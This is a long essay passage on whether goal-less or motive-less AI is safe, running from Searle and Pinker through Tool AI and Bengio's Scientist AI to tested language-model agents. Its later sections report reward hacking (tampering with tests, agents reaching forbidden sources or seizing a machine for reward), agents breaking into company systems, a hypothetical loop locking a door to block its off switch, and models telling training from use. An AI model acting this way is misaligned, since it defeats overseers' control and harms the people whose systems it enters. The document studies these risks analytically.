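Searle's theory begins by distinguishing two kinds of fact. *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (The Hedgehog Review, 2014) illustrates them with his examples. Mountains and molecules exist whatever anyone thinks about them, while money and marriage exist only because people treat certain things as such. Searle calls the second kind observer-relative.

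He thought a machine's computations are observer-relative too. The word "computer" once meant a person who did sums for a living. When a person adds 2 and 2, the addition really happens in their mind, while a pocket calculator only passes through a series of electrical states. New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017) reproduces passages in which Searle argues that these states count as addition only because a conscious being can interpret them that way.

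Searle bases this on his best-known thought experiment, the Chinese Room. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese symbols to one another. In the version Searle wrote for Scientific American, people outside pass in a question about the person's favourite colour, and the person uses the rules to pass back an answer meaning that it is blue, though green is nice too. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. A computer running the same rules has nothing more to understand with than the person has, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

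Applied to Bostrom's warning, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Real beliefs and desires do not depend on an observer, and they require consciousness.
2. A computer has beliefs and desires only in the eyes of the people who interpret it.
3. So a computer has no real desires, and therefore no malicious ones.
4. A superintelligence that set out to destroy us from malice would need real malice.
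5. So superintelligent computers will not destroy us on their own.

Searle allowed two exceptions. People could program robots to kill every human they recognize, and they might one day build an artificial brain, perhaps from quite different materials. That brain would have to produce consciousness and not just model it, in the way that an artificial heart pumps blood and a computer model of a heart does not. Searle therefore offers no reassurance about such a machine, which could have motives as real as ours.

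### From no malice to no danger

If Searle is right about computers and consciousness, his fourth step is hard to dispute. But his fifth step leaves out the words "from malice", and Bostrom had not predicted malice. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that Bostrom sets aside whether a machine could have "true intentionality" in a footnote in *Superintelligence*, as irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle does not mention the footnote.

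Searle anticipated the objection that appropriate behaviour is enough. He granted that nobody need care whether a computer is conscious if it can fly aeroplanes, drive cars and win at chess, but insisted that a malicious motivation has to be real for us to worry about it. A commenter in Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022), an online discussion of the review, found that Searle supported this by comparing a spell-checking program with human thought. Even if that comparison shows that a spell-checker has no psychology, it doesn't show that a machine without psychology is safe.

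*Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) replied that Searle had it backwards, because the danger of a machine lies in its behaviour. Hibbard had earlier argued against Yudkowsky that an intelligent machine would not mistake a tiny smiley for a human face, but this time he was arguing that machines can be dangerous. Google went to great lengths to make its self-driving cars safe, without first having to settle whether the cars were conscious. MIRI uses the example of faulty trading software that cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, though the software had no motive to harm the firm.

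Searle's own example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. He argued that it did not literally play chess, since it was not conscious of its queen, its opponent or anything else. Even if he was right, that did not prevent Deep Blue from winning. MIRI asks the reader to imagine standing on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue moves a robotic knight that crushes whatever it captures. Anyone in that position would want to know which outcomes the program brings about, and how good it is at doing so, before asking whether it meets the definition of a chess player.

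The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, concedes the word "desire" to Searle. If a machine has no real desires, Häggström says, we can call what it has "z-desires", with the z standing for zombie. A modern chess program tunes its scoring formula by playing against itself, as Samuel's checkers program did. If this leads it to give a high score to positions where both its rooks stand on the c-file, one of the board's columns, behind certain arrangements of pawns, it will steer its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. The program then has a z-desire to put its rooks on the c-file, and its opponent faces the same moves as if the desire were real.

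Häggström adds that Searle admitted that a computer could in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Some people come to want terrible things. A computer copy of such a person's brain would form the corresponding z-desire and act on it just as the person would. Searle must either accept this or withdraw the admission.

Searle's comparison with the heart also weakens his argument here. Ned O'Gorman, who wrote the *Hedgehog Review* piece, objects that an artificial heart reproduces only some of what a heart does, and asks whether it can skip a beat in a moment of terror. A patient who only needs blood pumped does not need it to. In the same way, a machine that reproduces the brain's power to plan and act can be dangerous, whatever else about the brain it lacks. Unlike a simulated heart, which pumps no blood, a chess program connected to a robotic arm physically moves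 the pieces.

### Pinker on the will to dominate

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker offers a similar reassurance, but his theory of mind is nearly the opposite of Searle's. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) describes beliefs as a kind of information, thinking as a kind of computation and motivation as "a kind of feedback and control". On this view machines can have motivation, in a sense close to a functional goal, but Pinker asks why they should be motivated to take over.

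He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans, natural selection supplied goals such as beating rivals and gathering resources. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 book extract in Popular Science, he adds that a designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures so generous that they barbecue themselves for people to eat.

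LeCun and Zador later argued along the same lines, and Russell's coffee robot is a reply to Pinker too. But Pinker also responds to the worry that machines will take orders too literally. He considers an AI that is told to maintain the water level behind a dam and floods a town. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but too foolish to test it, and a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but too foolish to understand a request. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is intelligence itself, not an addition that engineers might forget.

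This does not fit well with Pinker's first argument, that goals come from outside intelligence. On that view, the dam controller has a conflict to weigh only if somebody has given it the town's safety as a goal. Greater intelligence would help it balance the goals it has, but would not supply a missing one.

Pinker's argument about testing is stronger. Engineers build in safeguards and fix faults as they go, and an AI that cannot interpret an ordinary request will not sell. How much this protects us depends on how fast the machines improve. In 2015 Pinker thought that progress was extremely slow and that there would be plenty of time for corrections. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, complains that Pinker has treated further gains as implausible at every stage since GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. Alexander is hardly a neutral witness, since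 his letter is hostile enough to bring up duelling. Still, METR found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, which would leave less time for corrections than Pinker expected.

Pinker now argues that no intelligence is good at everything, and that any system has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. This is a good argument against the possibility of an all-knowing machine. But a machine can be dangerous while knowing much less, and laboratories already let AI systems run experiments.

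### Shermer on feelings, and the *Bulletin*'s reply

Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, thinks a machine would need feelings to threaten us. In a 2015 essay on Edge, he describes emotions as shortcuts that evolution gave us. People feel hungry instead of calculating how many calories they need, and jealous instead of working out the genetic cost of raising another man's child. Nobody has built these feelings into computers, he argues, so it will "never occur to them" to turn on us.

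Two years later, in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, he added that a computer would have to have emotions to "want" to turn the world into paperclips. He relies on the science writer Michael Chorost, whose argument is set out more fully in Skeptic's *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*. Chorost argues that an AI will not want to do anything until it has feelings, and that it will then care about rewards and punishments, including punishments from us, and will have to develop a moral sense to get along in a human world. In his view, by the time it can imagine covering the Earth with solar panels, it will know that doing so is wrong.

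Torres (2017) replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, which compares a superintelligence without feelings to a bulldozer whose throttle somebody has wedged forward with a shoe. The bulldozer can wreck a city without feeling anything. Torres also borrows Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which needs no emotion to hit its target.

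Shermer's article, which Torres was answering and which Pocketmags' *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat* reproduces in part, goes beyond the evil robots of films and fairly describes an "amoral" machine that destroys people inadvertently. But he then treats every goal as a feeling, which would mean the amoral machine could never act. One of his own examples counts against this. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* even though, he writes, it did not know that it was playing a game.

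The other half of Chorost's argument is also weak, because the threat of punishment restrains those who expect to be caught by somebody stronger. A tyrant has feelings, but with a loyal army he can behave very badly for a long time. After a strong singularity, people would be trying to punish a machine that could outwit them.

### When a machine has a goal

The missile is a better example than the bulldozer because it turns to follow its target. A bulldozer with a wedged throttle goes straight ahead, so anyone who sees it coming can step aside. The chess program is a better example still, because it finds steps that nobody specified.

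| System | What it does when something gets in its way | Source of the outcome | Source of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldozer with a wedged throttle | Pushes on in the same direction, or stalls | Nobody is aiming it at anything | None beyond driving forward |
| Heat-seeking missile | Turns and follows the target | The person who fires it | A steering rule from its designers |
| Chess program | Looks for another way to win | Its programmers | Its search and its games against itself |

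The missile and the chess program have goals in the functional sense, as their behavior shows when circumstances change. A weak player facing a strong program cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win, because it will find a way to do so whatever the player tries. Anyone who refused on principle to speak of the program's goal would have to give up this very reliable prediction.

Searle's defenders can still object that this makes it too easy to attribute goals. If a goal is only what an observer assigns, a rock could have the goal of lying still, or of winning at chess.

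J. Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths in London, makes this worry precise in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He argues that, over a limited time, one can match the successive states of any open physical system to a program's steps on one particular input. If running the right program were enough for consciousness, rocks and cups of tea would be conscious too, which Bishop thinks is absurd. If the argument also worked for goals, a rock could have the goal of checkmating Kasparov. Chalmers and others dispute Bishop's argument.

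But the matching covers only one input. Suppose someone labels a rock's states to match a chess program's steps in a particular game, and the opponent then makes a different fifth move. The program changes its reply, but the rock goes through the same states as before, so its labels no longer match the game being played. Having a functional goal depends on how a system responds across many such changes, so the rock does not have one, even if Bishop is right about consciousness.

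Floridi made a related point in his letter answering the review. Whether something is food depends on the eater as well as the substance, but some things, such as sand, are never food. Similarly, people may decide which systems are worth describing in terms of goals, but their decision doesn't affect whether the missile turns. Floridi does agree with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know anything. He calls them no cleverer than a toaster but says they outperform us in more and more tasks, and he thinks the pressing question is what our surroundings allow them to achieve.

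Bishop also suggests that a robot's apparent goals are at best the reflection of "a deep rooted longing in its designer". That may be true of the goal of winning at chess, but it is not true of a goal such as having rooks on the c-file, which the designer may have had no opinion about.

### Bishop's humanity gap

A more promising defence of Searle's conclusion is that machines without minds will never be capable enough to threaten us. *It's not Intelligence*, a 2016 post on the blog Conscious Entities, argued that a takeover would need real desires, plans and intentions, which computers only imitate. Readers answered that a good enough imitation would do. The blogger conceded that a machine could be a threat without any intentions, but still thought imitations much less frightening. He pointed out that ants imitate intentional behaviour very well, yet an ants' nest would not fare well against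 a human city. This defence is a prediction about how good the imitation can become, so evidence can count for or against it.

Besides his argument about rocks and the Chinese Room, Bishop supports such a prediction with one that the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose based on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem applies to any consistent set of formal rules, F, that a computer could follow and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". Because F is consistent, G is true but F cannot prove it. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can nevertheless see that G is true, so the mathematician must be doing something that no computer following F can do.

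Bishop concludes that there is a "humanity gap". He expects computers to keep getting better at particular tasks, but he holds that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the same AI working alone, so the singularity will never come.

The weak point in Penrose's argument is the condition that F is consistent. The rules of F are enough to prove that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. The mathematician gets further than F only by knowing that F is consistent, and nobody knows this about rules as complicated as those of a large AI system. A machine also doesn't have to be consistent to do good mathematics. It can try out ideas, make mistakes and check its work, as people do.

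Later events pose a problem for Bishop's argument. In late 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the reaction, including a warning from Meta's chief AI officer that "superintelligence is arriving". If Claude can do mathematics at this level without genuine insight, as Bishop could argue, then we can infer little from a lack of insight about what machines will be unable to do.

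This work still fits part of Bishop's prediction, since a person and a machine did it together. In late 2026, people at DeepMind and Anthropic also still chose research directions and made the most important contributions to training new models. The humanity gap therefore exists for now, but nothing in Gödel's theorem explains why a machine that can contribute to research mathematics couldn't choose a research project. Ordinary limits of training and experience explain the gap just as well, and engineers can work on those limits.

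Bishop thinks the physicist Stephen Hawking was wrong to fear the singularity. But he agrees with Hawking that AI could threaten humanity's existence, even if the gap is permanent. His reason is what he calls "artificial stupidity". He takes an example from a Human Rights Watch report, in which a frightened mother runs after her two children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would recognize her fear and the children's game, but an autonomous weapon might register one person running towards it and two others with guns.

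Machines that understand nothing can also drive one another to absurd results. In April 2011, two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon pushed the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93. Simple rules can produce such a price. If one program always charges 1 percent less than its rival and the other always charges 25 percent more, each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24. A $50 book then passes $20 million after 61 rounds. Nobody had to buy the book, but Bishop fears that autonomous weapons on a border such as Korea's could escalate in the same way after a minor incursion, with nuclear arms on one side.

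### What "no motives" can mean

Searle's arguments support step 1 of the no-motive argument if a motive is something the machine feels. On that reading, the step is plausible for today's computers, though nobody can prove it. Pinker concedes that the computational theory of mind has never explained subjective experience, and says he would take the idea of machine consciousness seriously if a robot asked, unprompted, why it had such experiences. That test would be hard to run now, because the question appears many times in the human writing used to train models. But a lack of feelings doesn't make a machine harmless, since the missile and the chess program feel nothing and still pursue their targets.

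Step 1 would offer real protection if it meant that the machine does not steer towards any outcome. Such a machine could still go wrong, as the bulldozer does, but it would not work around people trying to stop it. Read this way, though, step 1 is false even of a chess program, whether or not Searle's theory of consciousness is correct. Anyone who wants a highly capable machine without goals will therefore have to design it that way.

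## From Tool AI to Scientist AI: proposals for a machine with no goals

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people could build a very intelligent machine without giving it goals. He was criticizing the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his example, Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does.

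### A map that does not drive

A route planner and a self-driving car can make the same calculation, comparing possible routes to find the one with the best score. The car then drives that route, while the planner only shows it to a driver, who can brake if a bridge has collapsed. According to the forum encyclopedia entry *Tool AI*, Karnofsky agreed that a generally intelligent agent would be dangerous but thought that nobody needed to build one.

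He also distinguished his tool from an "oracle", a machine with its own aims that people confine and question. A tool has no aims that would give it a reason to escape, so people don't need to confine it.

The route planner has a goal in the functional sense, which is to find and display a route, but it does nothing to make the driver follow it. Karnofsky's proposal likewise has the machine make plans and leaves people to act on them, so they can review each plan first. How much this helps depends on how well they can judge the plans. A driver can check a route at a glance, but nobody can check a 400-page plan for redesigning a power grid that quickly.

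Yudkowsky replied the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, which called such machines "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". Critics took his main point to be that, in a powerful enough tool, there is no real difference between informing users and manipulating them. A plan for curing a disease may have thousands of consequences, and the machine has to choose a few to display. If its programmers reward it for summaries that lead users to adopt good plans, then even though it only displays text, it will learn what persuades people and may leave out side effects that put them off.

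The critics objected that Yudkowsky had picked one dangerous kind of tool from a vast range. They had a point, because programmers could instead reward summaries that let readers correctly answer questions about the side effects. But that means choosing the right goal for the machine, which Karnofsky had hoped to avoid.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool can lead to an agent. Someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. The tool has answered correctly without any wish to be free, and its owner may gladly follow the advice.

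### Why agents may beat tools

Owners may also take this step without any advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that tools will be less intelligent and less economically valuable than agents.

The economic argument for agents is mostly that tools have to wait for people. Suppose a job takes 50 steps, the software needs a second for each, and a person needs ten minutes to read and approve each one. An agent that doesn't wait for approval finishes in under a minute, while a tool of the same quality takes more than eight hours, nearly all of it spent on the person's review. A company that trusts the software will be tempted to stop checking each step.

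Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn, because it can choose what to find out next. Suppose a material melts at some whole number of degrees between 1 and 1,000. A system that chooses its own tests can halve the range each time and find the melting point in 10 tests. A system that only sees the results of randomly chosen tests has to wait until they include both the melting point and the degree just below it, which takes about 1,500 tests on average.

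Large language models are evidence against the strongest form of this argument. They acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text they had no part in choosing. But companies then trained them further by having them attempt problems with checkable answers and rewarding success. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports that the best score on a set of real software problems rose from 2 percent at the start of 2024 to 71.7 percent that December. Other improvements probably contributed to the rise, but the companies had found it worth the money to have models learn by acting.

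In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues against picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent and proposes thinking of it as a large collection of services, each with a limited job. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* uses Google Translate as an example. It could become far better at translating without having any plans for the world. Someone building a hospital could use one service for the design, another for the budget and a third to look for errors, and no single system would need a lasting goal. This describes much of the software industry well, but people can also connect bounded services into something that pursues a goal. Drexler doesn't deny this, and in a later passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

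### How Scientist AI is meant to work

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped invent the methods behind today's AI, thinks that training can give a system goals nobody intended. A model that imitates human writing may pick up human drives, and a model that people reward for pleasing answers may learn to steer those people. Karnofsky assumed that a program which only displays its results has no hidden aims. Bengio wants to change the training, because limiting a system to text would leave any unintended goals in place.

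In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model produces theories that explain observations, and an inference engine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. They wanted it to help human scientists, act as a check on other AI systems, and help people build more intelligent AI safely.

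In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three ingredients: intelligence, goal-directedness, and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. Karnofsky's tool has few affordances. A Scientist AI would also have few and, as far as its designers can manage, no preference about how the world turns out. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* objects that enough intelligence can bring goal-directedness and affordances with it. That is possible, but the objection needs an explanation of how the system would acquire a goal, and the design tries to block each of the likely ways.

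The first step is to label the training data. Direct measurements, mathematical proofs and program outputs count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as something somebody said. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes "A certain website claimed in a certain year that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false.

The system then has to explain why people said what they said, and one possible explanation is always that the claim is true. Bayes' rule shows why repetition alone would not convince it. The rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the likelihood of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its likelihood if the claim is false. If the members of a club would be equally likely to repeat a claim whether or not it was true, this ratio is 1, and even a million repetitions do not change the odds. A measurement that is 20 times more likely if the claim is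 true raises even odds to 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent.

The central component, which the 2026 papers call the Predictor or estimator, takes a statement and returns a probability. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, gives an example in which the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the probability is 0.05. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer or generator, suggests hypotheses and lines of argument, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. The Explainer is allowed to produce misleading arguments because it has no authority over the answer.

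The designers try to train the Predictor so that it has no stake in the outcome. Its training score depends only on a fixed dataset and its starting assumptions. Nobody feeds back the results of using its answers, and engineers choosing between versions of the model may compare them only on the fixed data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call this *consequence invariance*. It rules out the usual kind of training by reward, in which a system tries something and learns from how well it turned out. New observations can still be added to a larger dataset for a later training run.

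Finally, a guardrail decides whether to release an answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. Before releasing that number, the surrounding software queries the Predictor again to compare the likelihood of harm with and without the user getting the answer. If the answer would raise the risk too much, the software withholds the prediction. The guardrail does consider consequences, but through a rule that people wrote and can inspect.

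### How strong the guarantee is

Even with this training, a network might by accident turn into something dangerous. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of that:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here "dangerous" means that the Predictor would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set threshold, even with the guardrail in place. Suppose randomly initialized networks are sorted into groups with about the same training error. R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

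The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty lies in showing that C and R are small. For C, Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in the training signal favours dangerous Predictors, so training would produce them only by accident. For R, they argue that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that, to cause such harm, would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1 percent and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

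But errors in a neural network are rarely independent. A network that wrongly learned that flattery never harms anyone could make most of those 10,000 mistakes at once. Bengio and colleagues call the calculation illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. But they say that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

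The theorem also leaves out harm from honest mistakes and from people who misuse honest answers. It assumes that an ideal Predictor with the same data would be safe behind the guardrail, which is doubtful if the data contain too little information about some hazard. Everything else depends on how the training data are labelled, but the paper only lists requirements for that labelling. The result is best read as a precise statement of what would have to be true for the design to be safe.

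### What LawZero has built and tested

LawZero started in June 2025. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in April 2026, Bengio described two kinds of planned experiment. LawZero would train small models from scratch by the new method and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also retrain existing open models to behave more like a Scientist AI, which is faster but gives up the mathematical guarantees.

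As of November 2026, LawZero's research page included neither comparison. The only experiment there tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal signals while it processed one sentence, by blanking some out or adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence it was. The models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because engineers sometimes blank out signals during training, so a model that notices might be able to tell training from ordinary use. The result is a reason to distrust current models, but it doesn't show that a Scientist AI would work.

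LawZero has raised money faster than it has produced results. Donors had given it about $35 million by the spring, and in July the chip company NVIDIA donated computing resources. In September Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars, which according to LawZero (2026) will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computers in Canada. The announcement describes Scientist AI as still under development.

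### Answers that change what they predict

Even Google Maps affects the traffic it forecasts when it sends thousands of drivers down the same side street. A forecaster with such influence can be accurate by making its forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

Suppose depositors withdraw their money from a bank if they read that it will probably fail. The bank fails with probability 0.2 if the published forecast is below 0.5, and with probability 0.99 otherwise. A published forecast of either 0.2 or 0.99 would therefore be accurate. Forecasts are commonly scored by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with lower scores being better. An accurate forecast p has an average score of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the low forecast and about 0.01 for the high one. A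 system rewarded for its accuracy after the event would therefore have an incentive to publish the high forecast, which makes the bank much more likely to fail.

Consequence invariance removes this reward because the Predictor is not scored on what happens to the real bank. The Predictor also estimates a different quantity, the probability that the bank would fail *if* a given number were published. It outputs 0.2 for the low forecast and 0.99 for the high one, and the surrounding software selects between them using a written rule.

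Somebody has to choose the rule. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest one that ignores consequences, such as picking the forecast that commits least about the future. Bengio and colleagues also allow a rule that prefers the safer outcome. Both rules give 0.2 for this bank. But if the two consistent forecasts were 0.01 and 0.6, the first rule would pick 0.6, and publishing that forecast would ruin a bank that was almost certainly sound. The rule that prefers the safer outcome avoids this, but it makes the software deliberately steer events.

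Sometimes no forecast can be accurate because people react to it. For example, a traffic jam might have a probability of 0.9 if the forecast is below 0.5, but only 0.1 if the forecast is 0.5 or higher, because drivers stay away. Every forecast would then be wrong. The smallest error the software could achieve is 0.4, by forecasting 0.5.

Bengio and colleagues also show how far their stricter, mathematical version of consequence invariance restricts steering. Imagine a counter that moves one step left or right at a time, starting from 0, and suppose that any moderate forecast of the next step makes itself true. Let b(z) be the amount by which the forecast probability of a step to the right exceeds one half when the counter stands at z. Left and right are mirror images in this example, and the training may not favour either, so

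b(−z) = −b(z)

It follows that b(0) = 0. A Predictor that steered the counter towards +3 from everywhere would have to push right at 0, so the condition rules it out. But a Predictor that always pushed the counter back towards 0 would satisfy the condition. The protection therefore depends on how symmetric the situation is. Bengio and colleagues note this limit but do not analyse how often it matters. Fornasiere and colleagues add that getting accurate answers to the "if a given number were published" questions is still an open problem.

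### A question-answerer in a loop

A short program can turn a good predictor into an agent. The program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carries out the best one and starts again. People tried something similar with early language models soon after OpenAI offered access to one in 2020.

Suppose such a program controls a machine that can lock a door to keep people from its off switch. The Predictor estimates that the task will succeed with probability 0.9 if the door stays open and 1 if the machine locks it. A loop that always carries out the action most likely to succeed will lock the door. The Predictor has no goal and gave honest estimates, but the combined system has a goal, and therefore the same reasons to resist interference as Omohundro's chess robot.

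Bengio doesn't object to all loops. He told 80,000 Hours that the next step after the guardrail is to build agents by asking how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If the safety goal is that people can still reach the switch, locking the door scores 0 and leaving it open still scores 0.9.

Stating a safety goal in ordinary language, such as leaving people able to intervene, improves on LeCun's idea of adding penalties one at a time. If the Predictor understands the phrase, the goal would cover tricks that nobody had listed. The Predictor can also allow for several readings when the meaning is unclear.

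But a loop also searches for plans, and it can find harmful ones that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail makes this mistake for one harmful plan in a thousand. If the loop generates a thousand different harmful plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If harmful plans also tend to achieve the user's goal better, the loop will choose one that got through. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm that held up under this kind of search would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They reply that their definition need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and not the training of the Predictor. This defends the Predictor well, but it is less convincing for an agent that searches for whatever the guardrail allows. Their paper leaves the safety of such agents to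 future work.

Users could also leave the safety goal out. Fornasiere and colleagues propose letting the public ask only factual questions and blocking questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. Another copy of the system would filter out harmful queries. These limits would stop many crude attempts at misuse, but a user could still ask whether a task will succeed if a door is locked, because that is a factual question. Whoever controls the full system could remove the restrictions, and Bengio acknowledges that somebody might do so and tell the AI to fend for itself.

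### Commercial pressure

Gwern's economic argument has held up well. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), written at Google Cloud, says that companies and researchers increasingly use language models as autonomous agents for whole research projects. It names four systems that can review the literature, form hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes similar systems connected to automated laboratories, where each round of results leads to the next experiment. Such a system is usually called an "AI Scientist", a confusing name because the system does almost everything that Bengio's Scientist AI is supposed not to do.

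The shift is far from complete. These accounts show what people are building but don't measure how much research is now done by agents, and at Google DeepMind most code changes still needed a person in October 2026. But science is clearly moving toward agents, even though it was the field where a system that only answers questions should have had its best chance.

A Scientist AI has no drive to run experiments. If two theories fit the existing data equally well, it averages over them without seeking more data. People could ask it which experiment would best separate the theories, run that experiment themselves and add the result to the next dataset. This keeps some of the advantage that Gwern attributes to choosing one's own tests, but each round must wait for people and new training, while a competitor's agent can run the next experiment immediately.

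When LawZero was founded, Bengio rejected the claim that the benefits of AI require agents. By April 2026 he accepted that agents are what "the world is demanding", but he gave several reasons companies might still adopt his design. It can use the same kinds of neural network and mostly the same data as current models. It might generalize better, because it learns what causes what. Companies could also use it early on as a guardrail for the agents they already sell.

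His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why companies were not investing in the method if it was likely to produce more capable models. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that the companies were too busy with small improvements to their current methods. The first reason no longer applies, because the paper came out in July. The second is plausible, and Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) also reports his view that most leading laboratories stay with agents because of quick profits and lower costs. But a company can reasonably wait for evidence before changing its whole method, and a direct comparison of small models would be the cheapest way to provide some.

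Bengio therefore wants a coalition of countries to fund safe AI and agree on rules for it, rather than relying on the market alone. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that in November 2026 he called on companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable systems. The Canadian and German money is a start, but he says training a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models would cost billions. The guardrail is cheaper and gives companies no reason to stop selling agents. If companies adopt only the guardrail, step 1 of the no-motive argument may hold for the system that checks the plans, but the agents that make the plans would still have goals.

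## Language models under test, 2024 to 2026: do they do only what they are asked?

Most of the agents that companies now sell are language models with access to tools, and some people apply the no-motive argument to them. They say that a language model only predicts text, and that it does nothing until somebody sends it a prompt, stops when it has answered, and wants nothing in between. On this view, a menacing sentence from a language model means no more than one in a novel.

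This account of the mechanism is mostly right. The model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, software picks one, and the calculation starts again. But a chess program also waits for its opponent to move, and it still plays to win. Step 2 of the argument depends on what a model does once it has a prompt, and an agent can now work on a single prompt for days. Researchers have tested this in invented situations, and in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into the systems of real companies.

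### From predicting text to pursuing a goal

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, much of which describes people pursuing goals. To continue a story about a burglar, it has to predict what the burglar would do next, so it learns to produce purposeful behaviour whether or not it has any purpose.

Companies then train the model further on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers. This training strengthens whatever led to success, including methods that nobody intended.

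Training can quickly make tampering common, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model attempts programming tasks honestly 99 times in 100 and otherwise tampers with the test that checks its work. Honest attempts succeed one time in ten, and tampering succeeds nine times in ten. If each round of training makes the model imitate its successful attempts, the odds of tampering grow ninefold per round, and the share of attempts that involve tampering rises from 1 percent to 8, then 45, then 88 percent. If a task has no honest solution, only tampering succeeds, so the model tampers in every attempt after one round.

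Real training is messier, but OpenAI found the same pattern when it reviewed the training of a research model. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, although the site had no function for this. It took control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward. Such behaviour became more common as a training run went on. These rewards can make a model more likely to look for a way around an obstacle without giving it a desire for reward, as Turner argued about reward in general.

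### Role play and stable preferences

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, offer a way to talk about such systems without attributing wants to them. They describe a dialogue agent as playing a character, which can have aims even though the model has none. The prompt sketches the character, and the novels, biographies and interviews in the training text supply "a vast repertoire of archetypes" for filling it in. If a conversation drifts towards a love triangle, for example, the agent may start to play the rejected lover.

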